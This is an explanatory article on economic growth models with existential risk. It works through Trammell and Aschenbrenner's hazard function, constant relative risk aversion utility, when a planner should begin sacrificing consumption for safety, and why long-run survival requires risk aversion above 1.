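# How much a society should sacrifice to avoid existential catastrophe, and when: models with constant relative risk aversion and discounting

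## The choice between consumption and survival

Growth models with existential risk describe a society whose technology makes it richer but also able to destroy itself. Nuclear physics led to both power stations and warheads, and techniques that help biologists design vaccines also help them engineer pathogens. A society that adopts everything it invents will consume more but face a higher risk of destroying itself. It can lower that risk by leaving some inventions unused or by spending part of its income on safety, but both reduce consumption. Economists use these models to work out how much consumption the society should give up, and at what stage of its development.

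An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) sets out the model on which most of the later discussion rests. Like most growth models, it assumes a planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses policy to maximise welfare over time. The planner is a benchmark, and real governments may do far worse.

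### Hazard and survival

The hazard rate, written δ, is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a paper on slowing AI development, works through a short case. Suppose the hazard is 0.01 in every month of a year. The twelve months sum to 0.12, which gives the society a chance of e^(−0.12), or about 89 percent, of getting through the year, and so a risk of about 11 percent. The risk comes out a little under 12 percent because the later months pose a danger only if the society has survived the earlier ones. In general, the probability of surviving to date t is

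S_t = e^(−X_t), where X_t is the sum (strictly, the integral) of the hazard rate from now until t.

Cumulative risk, X, is that sum over all future time. The society has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe if X is finite, and no chance if it is infinite.

The table compares three societies that all start with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Nicholas Stern used that figure in his 2007 review of the economics of climate change, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner adopt it for the present day. In the first society, the hazard stays constant. In the second, it falls by about 1 percent a year. In the third, it falls in proportion to 1/t, reaching half its starting value after 100 years and a third after 200.

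| Chance of surviving | Constant hazard | Falling about 1% a year | Falling like 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 94% | 93% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 90% | 79% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 90% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 years | effectively 0 | 90% | 40% |
| Forever | 0 | 90% | 0 |

A constant hazard, however small, makes eventual catastrophe certain. Cutting it tenfold would lengthen the average wait from 1,000 years to 10,000, but catastrophe would still be certain. The society whose hazard shrinks by 1 percent a year faces a cumulative risk of only 0.1 over all of time, most of it in the first two centuries. If the hazard falls as 1/t, it approaches zero, but catastrophe is still certain because the cumulative risk grows without limit, though ever more slowly. To have a chance of surviving indefinitely, a society must keep reducing its hazard fast enough for the cumulative risk to stay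 finite.

This arithmetic also applies to a society that stops developing. If it already has dangerous technology, its hazard stays constant, as in the first column of the table. In the abstract of a later revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize much of the existing literature for treating stagnation as perfectly safe.

"Survival" here means avoiding a catastrophe that humans cause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, out of the hazard rate, citing an estimate that the total natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year.

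### What extra consumption is worth

To compare a loss of consumption with a loss of life, the planner needs a measure of how much welfare consumption brings. The usual choice is utility with constant relative risk aversion:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), and u(C) = log C when γ = 1.

C is consumption per person, and γ, the coefficient of risk aversion, controls how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. One more unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ). At γ = 2, a person who consumes twice as much as another gets a quarter as much benefit from one more unit.

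The name "constant relative risk aversion" comes from choices about gambles. A person offered an even chance of permanently doubling or halving their consumption accepts if γ = 0.5, is indifferent if γ = 1, and refuses if γ = 2. The aversion is constant and relative in the sense that each person gives the same answer whether rich or poor. The same curvature of the utility function governs how a planner weighs consumption in a richer year against consumption in a poorer one, even though that choice involves no gamble.

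What matters most for existential risk is how the value of a doubling changes along the way:

| Consumption rises | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| from 2 to 4 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| from 4 to 8 | 1.66 | 0.69 | 0.125 |
| from 64 to 128 | 6.63 | 0.69 | 0.008 |

With γ = 0.5, each doubling of consumption adds about 1.4 times as much welfare as the one before. With log utility (γ = 1), every doubling adds the same amount. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and the total gain from raising consumption above 1 approaches 1. Whenever γ exceeds 1, utility has a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1). Trammell and Aschenbrenner take γ = 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, which puts the ceiling at 2. A society that consumes 100 units is already 90% of the way to it.

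When γ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and the value of faster growth is no longer comparable to the value of survival. Faster growth only brings a society sooner to a level of welfare it would have approached anyway, so the benefit shrinks with time. A catastrophe takes away every later year, each worth nearly the maximum. When γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and much higher consumption can still be worth some risk to survival.

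The "− 1" in the formula affects choices about life and death because, with the utility of death set at zero, it fixes the consumption level at which a year of life is exactly as good as no life (here, C = 1). In most of economics it would not matter, since adding a constant to utility does not change choices between bundles of goods.

### The planner's objective

Planners in these models also discount. The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which they mark down future welfare, either out of impatience or because some natural disaster might strike first. At ρ = 2 percent, a year of welfare 35 years from now counts half as much as one today, and a year five centuries from now counts about one part in 22,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner maximises

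∫ e^(−ρt) S_t u(C_t) dt,

which is the welfare of every future year, weighted by the discount factor and by the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy it. A catastrophe costs the planner the whole remainder of that sum, v, the value of the future.

The objective does not reward survival for its own sake, and at ordinary discount rates the planner is close to indifferent about the year 3000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose this setup deliberately. If even an impatient planner makes a society safe, the case for safety does not depend on persuading people to care about distant generations.

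### Technology, sacrifice and danger

The model itself has few parts. The technology level, A, is the highest consumption the society could have if it gave up nothing for safety. It grows at a constant rate g, whatever the planner does. The planner chooses x, the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, so that

C = Ax, with x between 0 and 1.

If x is 0.9, the society gives up a tenth of what it could consume. It may do this by banning a risky production process or by moving workers and money into something like pandemic detection, and both are represented the same way in the model.

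The hazard rate depends on both quantities:

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

The constant δ̄ only scales the hazard. The exponent α determines how fast the hazard rises with technology: if policy is fixed, a 1 percent rise in A raises the hazard by about α percent. With α = 1 and technology growing at 2 percent a year, the hazard doubles every 35 years in a society that takes no precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner deliberately make this pessimistic assumption to concede that technology has so far made the world more dangerous and would continue to do so under unchanged policy.

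The exponent β measures how effectively sacrificing consumption lowers the hazard. A 1 percent cut in x lowers the hazard by about β percent. Requiring β to exceed 1 gives safety spending diminishing returns. At β = 2, giving up the first tenth of consumption removes 19 percent of the hazard, while giving up the last tenth would remove only 1 percent of the original hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for β > 1 from first principles and from published cost estimates for various risk-reducing measures.

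More hangs on the requirement that β exceed α. Substituting x = C/A into the hazard function gives

δ = δ̄ A^(α−β) C^β.

Suppose technology doubles and the society spends the entire gain on safety, so that consumption stays the same and x falls by half. With α = 1 and β = 2, the better technology doubles the hazard and the safety spending divides it by four, so the hazard falls by half overall. If α instead exceeds β, with α = 2 and β = 1.5, the hazard rises by about 41 percent, even though all the new wealth went into safety. People could then drive the hazard towards zero only by driving their own consumption towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner count as another way of destroying civilisation.

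The model therefore allows for survival only if β > α, which is an assumption. Nobody has measured α or β for existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the values 1 and 2 in their simulation, and they chose them partly to make the graph easy to read. They defend β > α mainly on the grounds that otherwise catastrophe comes whatever the pace of growth, which leaves nothing to decide. Aschenbrenner gave a similar warning in the earlier paper from which this model descends. If risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly, it may be impossible to avert catastrophe in the end.

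Survival is feasible when β is above α, but the planner must also be willing to give up enough consumption to achieve it. That willingness depends on γ, ρ and how good life already is.

The hazard function depends on the level of technology, not on how fast that level is rising, so it can describe only state risk. State risk is the danger of having nuclear weapons or engineered viruses in the world, and it builds up for as long as they exist. Transition risk, such as the danger that an experiment goes wrong the first time someone tries it, requires a different function.

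### Where the model comes from

Trammell and Aschenbrenner borrow their hazard function from environmental economics. It is a close copy of the damage function in Stokey's (1998) *Are There Limits to Growth?*, with extinction in place of pollution. Stokey modelled an economy that can produce more if it tolerates more pollution, and found that pollution first rises with income and then falls. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who had suggested a similar rise and fall for inequality.

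Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model shares a weakness with Stokey's, on which it is based. In Stokey's analysis, the share of potential output spent on cleaning up pollution approaches one in the long run, as Brock and Taylor (2004) note in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, a review of this literature. Actual pollution control has cost far less, at most 1 or 2 percent of GDP in the United States by most methods of counting, and Brock and Taylor infer that technical progress in abatement must have contributed much to reducing pollution. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, x also falls towards zero, although consumption keeps growing because A grows faster than x falls. If safety technology improves the way pollution control did, the model overstates the eventual sacrifice.

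The treatment of life and death comes from health economics. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) asked why the share of American resources spent on health rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000, and whether the rise was a mistake. They concluded that a rational society would do much the same. As people grow richer, a third car adds little to their lives, but an extra year to enjoy what they already have keeps its value. When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life, measured in goods, eventually rises about γ times as fast as consumption, so spending shifts towards staying alive. Their projections typically put the optimal health share above 30 percent by the middle of this century.

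Hall and Jones note that the health share keeps rising only if health spending keeps working. If living past 100 were technically impossible, further spending would eventually achieve nothing. The existential-risk model has no such barrier, since a low enough x brings the hazard as close to zero as the planner likes. Whether the hazard can be cut that far in the real world is an open question.

Jones (2010), in *Life and Growth*, a draft of a paper published in 2016, applied the same reasoning to economic growth as a whole, including a "Russian roulette" version in which a new idea may kill everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then solved for the best path of the hazard rate over time and derived the conditions under which a society that follows that path has some chance of lasting. They contrast this with work by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck on catastrophes that destroy a fixed proportion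 of consumption. Rich and poor societies would give up the same fraction of their income to avoid a catastrophe of that kind, but the fraction they would give up to avoid an existential catastrophe depends on how rich they are.

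## When the first sacrifice for safety is worth making

The planner should start giving up consumption when a small sacrifice would add more to welfare by lowering the hazard than it would take away by lowering consumption. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, each year's choice of x affects only that year's consumption and hazard. A society cannot store up safety for later, so the planner can weigh each year's sacrifice on its own.

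### The cost and gain of a small cut

Suppose the planner cuts consumption by 1 percent for one year. Each person loses 0.01 × C units, and each unit is worth C^(−γ), so the loss of welfare is

cost = 0.01 × C^(1−γ).

In return, the hazard falls by about β percent of its level, which is 0.01 × β × δ. A catastrophe would destroy the whole value of the future, v, so

gain = 0.01 × β × δ × v.

The probability that the society has survived so far multiplies both lines, so it cancels out. This makes sense because the planner faces the decision only if the society has survived.

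In the simulation described below, year 75 represents 2024. Consumption that year is about 9, the hazard is 0.108 percent a year and v is about 70. With γ = 1.5, the 1 percent cut lowers welfare by 0.0033 units. With β = 2, it also lowers the hazard by 0.002 percentage points, which, multiplied by v, gives a welfare gain of 0.0015. The gain is only about 45 percent of the loss, so the planner does not make the sacrifice.

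### The onset condition

Before any precaution, x equals 1, consumption equals A, and the hazard is δ̄A^α. Putting these into the two lines above gives the condition under which the planner should give up nothing:

A^(1−γ) ≥ δ̄ β A^α v.

The left side is the cost of the first small sacrifice and the right side is its gain. Onset is the moment when the two are equal. After that, the planner lowers x until the cost of a further cut has risen, and its gain has fallen, enough to make them equal again. The cost rises because people who consume less miss each further unit more, and the gain falls because safety spending has diminishing returns. Solving for x gives

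x = (δ̄ β A^(α+γ−1) v)^(−1/(β+γ−1)).

The expression in the first bracket is the gain from the first sacrifice divided by the loss it causes. While that ratio is below 1, the formula gives an x above 1, which would mean consuming more than the society can produce. In year 75 of the simulation, the formula gives an x of about 1.38. The planner would accept more danger in exchange for 38 percent more consumption if it could, but it can't, so it chooses x = 1.

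Economists say that a constraint "binds" when it stops someone from doing what they would otherwise choose. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the constraint that binds early on is x ≤ 1, the limit on how much people can consume. While it binds, society takes no precautions at all, and active precaution begins when it stops binding. "Binding" here therefore doesn't mean that safety rules have started to restrict the economy.

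### Why precaution starts only once

When γ is above 1, the welfare loss in the condition shrinks as technology advances. A 1 percent cut in consumption takes more goods from a rich society than from a poor one, but each good matters so much less to the rich society that its total welfare loss is smaller. At γ = 1.5, a fourfold rise in consumption halves the loss.

On the gain side, the hazard rises with A for as long as the society takes no precautions. The value of the future rises too, even though more advanced technology is more dangerous. Suppose one society has twice the technology of another. With α = 1 and β = 2, it can match the other's hazard by lowering x by a factor of about 1.41, and its people will still consume about 1.41 times as much. It can do this in every future year, so its future must be worth more. The argument requires β to be greater than α, the same assumption that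 makes survival feasible.

Because one side falls while the other rises, they can cross only once. Once precaution is worth beginning, it stays worthwhile, because the gain keeps growing relative to the loss. A single crossing requires only that α + γ exceed 1, which is always true when γ is at least 1. A society that is already rich or dangerous enough at the start of the model has no waiting period. If v were negative, because the planner expected most of the remaining years to be worse than no life, no sacrifice would be worth making.

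Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in slides from a January 2025 conference that the loss from a cut depends only on a society's current technology, while the gain depends on v and therefore on future growth. Two societies with the same technology may therefore have different onsets. The one that expects faster growth has more to lose and should begin at a lower level of A. A lower discount rate also raises v and brings the onset forward.

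In his 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner connected the waiting period with a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. A society may be advanced enough to destroy itself before it is rich enough to want to spend much on safety. In the model, even a planner who understood the danger perfectly would let it grow for a while, so the waiting period is not by itself evidence that anyone has made a mistake.

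### The published simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the whole path with one set of numbers:

| Parameter | Value | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate, ρ | 0.02 | central estimate in macroeconomics |
| Risk aversion, γ | 1.5 | central estimate in macroeconomics |
| Growth of technology, g | 0.02 | central estimate in macroeconomics |
| Initial technology, A₀ | 2 | makes a year of life worth four years of consumption in year 75 |
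| Exponents α and β | 1 and 2 | timing of the peak and a readable graph |
| Scale of the hazard, δ̄ | 0.00012 | hazard of about 0.1 percent in year 75 |

They suggest reading year 0 as 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible.

To find the onset, the planner needs v, which depends on everything the society will do later, including how much precaution it will take. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that only one value of v is consistent with the policy it leads to. Finding that value requires a computer, but a rough estimate is enough to date the onset fairly well.

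The highest value v could have gives the earliest possible onset. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is worth at most 2, and a permanent stream of 2 discounted at 2 percent is worth 100. With v = 100, the condition becomes A^(−1.5) = 0.00012 × 2 × 100 = 0.024, so A is about 12. Technology grows from 2 to 12 in about 90 years. The true v must be below 100, so the onset must come after year 90. A more realistic v of 75 puts the onset at A = 14.6, in year 99. Solving the full equations gives a v of about 73 at the onset and a date of about year 100, which matches the reported date when the hazard starts to fall.

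The next table shows how the decision changes up to that point. The last column gives the benefit the first small sacrifice would bring, as a share of its cost.

| Year | Technology (A) | Hazard per year | Value of the future (v) | Gain as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1949) | 2.0 | 0.024% | 50 | 3% |
| 25 (1974) | 3.3 | 0.040% | 59 | 8% |
| 50 (1999) | 5.4 | 0.065% | 65 | 20% |
| 75 (2024) | 9.0 | 0.108% | 70 | 45% |
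| 100 (2049) | 14.8 | 0.18% | 73 | about 100% |

Between year 0 and the onset, the ratio of gain to cost rises about thirtyfold, mostly because the hazard grows to 7.4 times its initial level. The falling value of extra consumption contributes a factor of 2.7, and the rising value of the future a factor of about 1.5. In this simulation, the growing hazard therefore does more than growing wealth to determine when precaution starts, although greater wealth also makes the planner more willing to give up consumption for safety, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe as "a luxury".

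The authors chose δ̄, α and β partly so that the hazard would begin to fall at about year 100, so the year 2049 is not a forecast. Modest changes to these parameters would move the date a long way. Doubling either the scale of the hazard or β would bring the onset forward by about 23 years if v stayed the same. A β of 20 instead of 2 would bring it forward by about 77 years, into the early 1970s. Errors in v matter much less, because v has a ceiling and changes slowly. A v that is 10 percent too high puts the onset only about three years too early.

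Once precaution begins, the sacrifice grows quickly. Ten years after the onset, the society gives up about 12 percent of what it could consume, and by year 150 it gives up about 46 percent. Consumption still rises throughout. The hazard, which had been growing by 2 percent a year, peaks at roughly 0.18 percent when precaution begins, then falls by only about half a percent a year. In year 200 it is still about 0.11 percent, slightly above its level in 2024.

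In the authors' model, the probability of long-run survival, counted from year 75, is about 65 percent. It is not higher because the risk declines slowly. Less than a tenth of the remaining cumulative risk falls in the 25 years before the sacrifices begin. The rest comes while the society is already making large sacrifices, and about a quarter of the total comes after year 400. The planner accepts this because, at a 2 percent discount rate, a faster decline would require sacrifices that outweigh the added safety.

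If society never started sacrificing for safety, x would stay at 1 and the hazard would keep doubling. The chance of surviving from year 75 to year 300 would then be less than 1 percent, compared with about 77 percent on the planner's path.

A short delay does much less harm. The first sacrifice is only just worth the consumption given up, so a society that starts five years late and then returns to the best policy adds less than 0.1 percentage points to its total risk. The extra consumption in those five years makes up for most of that loss. A delay of 50 years would lower the chance of long-run survival from about 65 to about 61 percent. In this simulation, the exact starting date matters little as long as the society starts and then tightens its precautions quickly.

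### Is it plausible to spend nothing at first?

In the basic model, the hazard rises only while society spends nothing on safety, and falls as soon as it spends anything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this is unappealing, because existential risk and the effort to reduce it have arguably both grown over the past century. Moynihan, a historian they cite, argues that 300 years ago people had essentially no concept of a human-made existential catastrophe, so nobody could have tried to prevent one. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that by 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk.

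That is only about one or two dollars in every million of world consumption, which is arguably close enough to zero for the basic model. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner think Ord's figure greatly understates the relevant sacrifice. It leaves out the consumption that people forgo because of regulation, and much of the spending that is partly meant to prevent smaller disasters but may also make an existential catastrophe less likely.

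A gradual increase in safety spending would fit other work on growth and safety better than a sudden start. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), standard models in which societies increasingly prioritize safety over growth seem consistent with the data. This is evidence that priorities shift toward safety, but it does not settle whether societies should initially spend nothing on it.

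The sacrifice starts suddenly because the basic model assumes that the first unit of safety has a finite benefit. Giving up the first 1 percent of consumption removes about 2 percent of the hazard, which is not worth the lost consumption when the hazard is small and the society is poor. Stokey's pollution model has the same sudden start for the same reason.

### When the first unit of safety is very productive

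In response, the paper changes the hazard function near x = 1 so that the benefit per unit of safety spending becomes infinite as spending approaches zero, which economists call a lower Inada condition. A tiny sacrifice then reduces the hazard only slightly, but the reduction is very large relative to the sacrifice. If the future has any positive value, some sacrifice is worth making from the beginning.

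The function they use is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β × [1 − (1 − x)^ε]/x, with ε between 1/2 and 1.

At ε = 1, the added factor equals 1, which gives the original function. The simulation uses ε = 0.6, so giving up 0.1 percent of consumption removes about 1.7 percent of the hazard, compared with 0.2 percent in the basic model. Giving up 1 percent removes about 7 percent instead of 2. The relative advantage shrinks as the sacrifice grows, and giving up half of all consumption removes 83 percent of the hazard instead of 75.

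Trammell and Aschenbrenner keep the other parameters but raise A₀ slightly, to 2.03, so that the hazard and the value of a year of life in year 75 don't change. The table compares the two versions. Its rounded figures come from solving the published equations.

| Year | Sacrifice, basic model | Sacrifice, variant | Hazard, basic model | Hazard, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1949) | 0 | 0.001% | 0.024% | 0.024% |
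| 25 (1974) | 0 | 0.01% | 0.040% | 0.040% |
| 50 (1999) | 0 | 0.1% | 0.065% | 0.065% |
| 75 (2024) | 0 | 1% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 100 (2049) | 0 | 9% | 0.18% | 0.13% |
| 150 (2099) | 46% | 42% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| 200 (2149) | 71% | 67% | 0.11% | 0.09% |

In the variant, the sacrifice grows about tenfold every 25 years until 2024. The hazard also rises, because technology at first adds danger faster than the small but growing sacrifice removes it. The hazard peaks at about 0.13 percent a little after year 110 and then declines smoothly. In the long run, the hazard and the sacrifice change at the same rates as in the basic model, because those rates depend on how the hazard function behaves when x is close to zero.

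The variant answers the objection that the model cannot produce rising spending and rising danger at the same time. It is weaker evidence that the best policy has this shape, because the authors looked for a hazard function that would produce this pattern. They note that some other functions with a lower Inada condition make x fall rapidly from the outset, while others make early precautions so effective that the hazard falls even when technology is primitive.

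The amounts do not match explicit spending either. One percent of world consumption in 2024 would be more than $700 billion, thousands of times Ord's estimate. Regulation and general disaster prevention may account for part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much. If they account for little of it, either the world is spending far too little or the variant's parameters are wrong.

Some plausible accounts of safety also lack a lower Inada condition. In another version of their model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that every unit of consumption carries a small risk of catastrophe and that society can add safeguards, each of which fails independently with a fixed probability. The first safeguard then has a large but finite benefit, and society again spends nothing at first. This version is closer to the truth if there are no very cheap precautions when a danger is new. For some dangers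 there probably are, such as a rule against an especially reckless experiment, so a strict zero is hard to believe. Still, even the variant recommends giving up no more than about 0.1 percent of consumption during its first 50 years, so on these parameters a planner who spent nothing in that period would not have been far wrong.

### Safety that lasts

In both hazard functions, a sacrifice made this year lowers only this year's hazard, so safety work doesn't accumulate. That is a reasonable assumption for a ban that someone must keep enforcing, but not for research. In Gan's model of AI development, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that keeps protecting against later, more capable systems. Jones and Aschenbrenner also let inventors work on safety technology instead of conventional technology in their earlier growth models.

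The onset condition counts only one year of protection, so it understates the gain from measures that last longer. In year 75 of the basic simulation, one year of protection recovers about 45 percent of its cost. A measure with the same cost that lowered the hazard by the same proportion for three years would more than pay for itself, 25 years before the onset for one-year measures. How much earlier a society should begin depends on how long its safety knowledge stays useful. Methods for containing one kind of pathogen may do little against the next, and Gan finds that his results depend heavily on how well safety knowledge carries over to later systems. Where it carries over well, the planner should start funding research before restrictions on the use of dangerous technology become worthwhile.

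## Risk aversion and how strict precaution becomes

After onset, the planner follows the formula from the previous section:

x = (δ̄ β A^(α+γ−1) v)^(−1/(β+γ−1)).

At this x, the cost and the gain of a further small cut are equal, so C^(1−γ) = βδv. Rearranged, that is

δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv).

This is the hazard the planner tolerates. It is lower when the future is worth more and, if γ is above 1, when people consume more. The table uses the published simulation's values (α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5) and shows what happens after onset when one quantity doubles and the others stay the same.

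| What doubles | Share consumed (x) | Consumption (C) | Hazard (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology level, A | −34% | +32% | −13% |
| Scale of the hazard, δ̄ | −24% | −24% | +15% |
| Value of the future, v | −24% | −24% | −43% |

Better technology makes people richer and safer, because the planner divides the gain between consumption and safety. If technology is twice as dangerous as expected, the planner gives up about a quarter of consumption, and the hazard rises by only 15 percent. A more valuable future lowers the hazard most, but people consume less today.

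### Long-run rates above, at and below γ = 1

When γ is above 1, the value of the future approaches a ceiling of 1/(ρ(γ−1)), which is 100 in the simulation. Once v has almost stopped rising, only technology still changes in the formula, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive three constant growth rates:

- x falls at the rate g(α+γ−1)/(β+γ−1)
- consumption grows at the rate g(β−α)/(β+γ−1)
- the hazard falls at the rate g(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1).

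With technology growing at 2 percent a year, x falls by 1.2 percent a year, consumption grows by 0.8 percent and the hazard falls by 0.4 percent. At that rate the hazard halves in about 170 years. It falls slightly faster just after onset, by about half a percent a year, because v is still rising.

The next table varies γ and keeps the simulation's other values fixed. The survival figures are approximate solutions of the model for each γ, rounded to the nearest five points.

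| γ | Yearly change in x | Yearly growth of consumption | Hazard in the long run | Chance of long-run survival from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0% | 1.0% | settles at 0.5% a year | 0 |
| 1 | −1.0% | 1.0% | falls like 1/t | 0 |
| 1.1 | −1.05% | 0.95% | falls 0.1% a year | 20% |
| 1.5 | −1.2% | 0.8% | falls 0.4% a year | 65% |
| 2 | −1.3% | 0.7% | falls 0.7% a year | 85% |
| 3 | −1.5% | 0.5% | falls 1.0% a year | 95% |

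Survival is possible only if γ exceeds 1, whatever the discount rate. But a society with γ just above 1 is unlikely to survive, because its hazard falls so slowly that a great deal of risk accumulates.

Part of the improvement further down the table occurs because a higher γ, with the other parameters fixed, also makes a year of life in 2024 worth more. That year is worth about 8 years of consumption at γ = 2 and about 19 at γ = 3, compared with 4 in the published simulation. If A₀ and δ̄ are adjusted to keep the 2024 value of life and the 2024 hazard the same, the chances of survival for γ = 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 3 become roughly 30, 65, 80 and 85 percent.

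At γ = 1, the hazard multiplied by the time elapsed approaches ρ/((β−α)g), which equals 1 with these numbers. The hazard is therefore about 0.1 percent a year in year 1,000 and about 0.05 percent a year in year 2,000. A society that has lasted 1,000 years has roughly an even chance of reaching year 2,000, and if it does, roughly an even chance of reaching year 4,000. Every further doubling of its age carries about the same risk, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

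Below 1, the hazard settles at

δ* = (ρ − ρ̲)(1−γ)/(β+γ−1), where ρ̲ = g(β−α)(1−γ)/β.

The discount rate must exceed ρ̲; otherwise, a best policy may not exist. At γ = 0.5, ρ̲ and δ* are both 0.5 percent, and this value of δ* makes the average time until a catastrophe 200 years.

The society with γ = 0.5 fails even though it sacrifices a great deal. Its x falls by 1 percent a year, so after five centuries of precaution it gives up more than 99 percent of what it could consume. But technology adds 2 percent to the hazard each year, and with β = 2, a 1 percent fall in x removes only 2 percent, so the hazard does not fall. At γ = 1.5, x falls by 1.2 percent a year, which removes 2.4 percent of the hazard. The hazard then falls by about 0.4 percent a year, which is enough to make long-run survival possible.

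As γ rises, consumption growth approaches zero and the hazard's rate of decline approaches (β−α)g, or 2 percent a year. The planner then spends almost every gain from technology on safety, and a faster decline would require people to become steadily poorer.

When safety spending is more effective, society can reduce the hazard faster while giving up much less consumption growth. With β = 20 instead of 2 and γ back at 1.5, x needs to fall by only 0.15 percent a year. Consumption grows by 1.85 percent, nearly as fast as technology, and the hazard falls by 0.93 percent, more than twice as fast as before.

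### Why the threshold is 1

The tolerated hazard, C^(1−γ)/(βv), compares the welfare loss from a 1 percent cut in consumption with the value of the future. Whether it rises or falls as people get richer depends on which of the two grows faster.

When γ = 2, doubling consumption halves the welfare loss from a 1 percent cut in consumption. The value of the future hardly changes, because life was already near its maximum value. The planner can restore the balance between the two only by giving up a larger share of consumption, until the hazard is about half what it was. Since consumption grows exponentially, the hazard falls exponentially.

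With γ = 0.5, doubling consumption makes the welfare loss from a 1 percent cut about 1.41 times as large. The value of the future, which a catastrophe would destroy, also rises by a factor of about 1.41, because there is no ceiling on how good life can become. The two effects cancel, so the planner keeps accepting the same hazard as society gets richer.

When relative risk aversion is exactly 1, utility is logarithmic, so a 1 percent cut in consumption always reduces welfare by the same amount. Each doubling of consumption also adds the same amount of utility, so if consumption grows at a constant rate, the value of the future rises linearly over time. The hazard rate must then fall in proportion to 1/t, just too slowly for the cumulative hazard to stay finite.

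The threshold therefore depends on whether welfare has a ceiling that growing consumption can approach quickly enough. A planner who expects life to keep improving without limit will keep taking risks to reach the next improvement, even though they value survival highly. At γ = 0.5 the future is worth far more than at γ = 2, and its value grows forever.

### Extinction compared with a loss of consumption

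Greater wealth makes the planner more cautious because an existential catastrophe takes away life itself. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) uses the same utility function, but its main model does not have this effect. In that model, disasters such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism arrive at random and each destroys a random fraction of consumption, so the share of consumption that society would give up to prevent them does not change as society grows richer.

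One of their simpler examples shows why. Society would consume the same amount today and at a future date, but a catastrophe is certain to halve consumption at the later date. With γ = 2 and no discounting, people would sacrifice up to one third of their consumption at both dates to avert it. If everyone were 100 times richer, every welfare term in the comparison would shrink by a factor of 100, so the factor would cancel and people would still sacrifice up to one third.

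Now suppose the future catastrophe kills everyone. Death has a utility of zero, which does not change when people get richer, so the factor no longer cancels. With the utility function from the main model, the share that people would give up at both dates becomes

(C − 1)/(C + 1).

This share is one third at C = 2, the same as for the catastrophe that halves consumption. It rises to 80 percent at C = 9 and 98 percent at C = 100. The shares are this high because the catastrophe is certain, but the contrast also holds for small probabilities.

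Treating extinction as a loss of 100 percent of consumption would not fix this. When γ is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so a total loss would be infinitely bad. People would give up nearly everything to prevent it, even if they were barely better off than dead. Pindyck and Martin (2017) later added deaths to their framework in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* and examined how deaths change society's willingness to pay.

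Their original model also has a lesson about the total size of the sacrifice. Suppose two catastrophes threaten, each of which would halve consumption. Society would give up 40 percent of consumption to avert one of them, more than the one third it would give up if that catastrophe were the only threat. To avert both, it would give up 60 percent, not 80, because the first sacrifice makes people poorer and so the second hurts more. If each cost 35 percent to avert, society should avert only one, even though either would be worth averting if the other were left in place. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model uses a single x for every danger, which accounts for this rising cost but doesn't show which danger to tackle first.

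### Safeguards that back each other up

The threshold would matter less if it held only for one convenient hazard function, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version with independent safeguards provides a second test. If a laboratory has three such safeguards and each fails half the time, only one accident in eight gets past all of them.

A society that consumes the share x has (1−x)/x units of safety for each unit of consumption. The hazard is

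δ = A x e^(−b(1−x)/x),

where b measures how strong each safeguard is. At b = 0.69, one more safeguard per unit of consumption halves the risk.

When γ is above 1, long-run consumption grows at nearly the rate of technology, g, and each extra unit brings more danger. The planner adds safeguards fast enough to cut the danger per unit by γg a year, so the hazard falls by g(γ−1) a year. With g at 2 percent and γ at 1.5, the danger per unit falls by 3 percent a year and the hazard by 1 percent, compared with 0.4 percent in the basic model. If each safeguard halves the danger per unit, the planner adds one about every 23 years.

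The sacrifice also grows much more slowly. In the long run, x approaches b/(gγt), so x falls in proportion to 1/t rather than exponentially. After 1,000 years, people consume about 2 percent of what they could, compared with about 0.002 percent in the basic model.

The decline is faster because the safeguards become more powerful as x gets smaller. In the basic model, a 1 percent cut in x always lowers the hazard by β percent, but here that percentage rises as x falls. The basic model would give the same long-run decline, g(γ−1), if β were extremely large.

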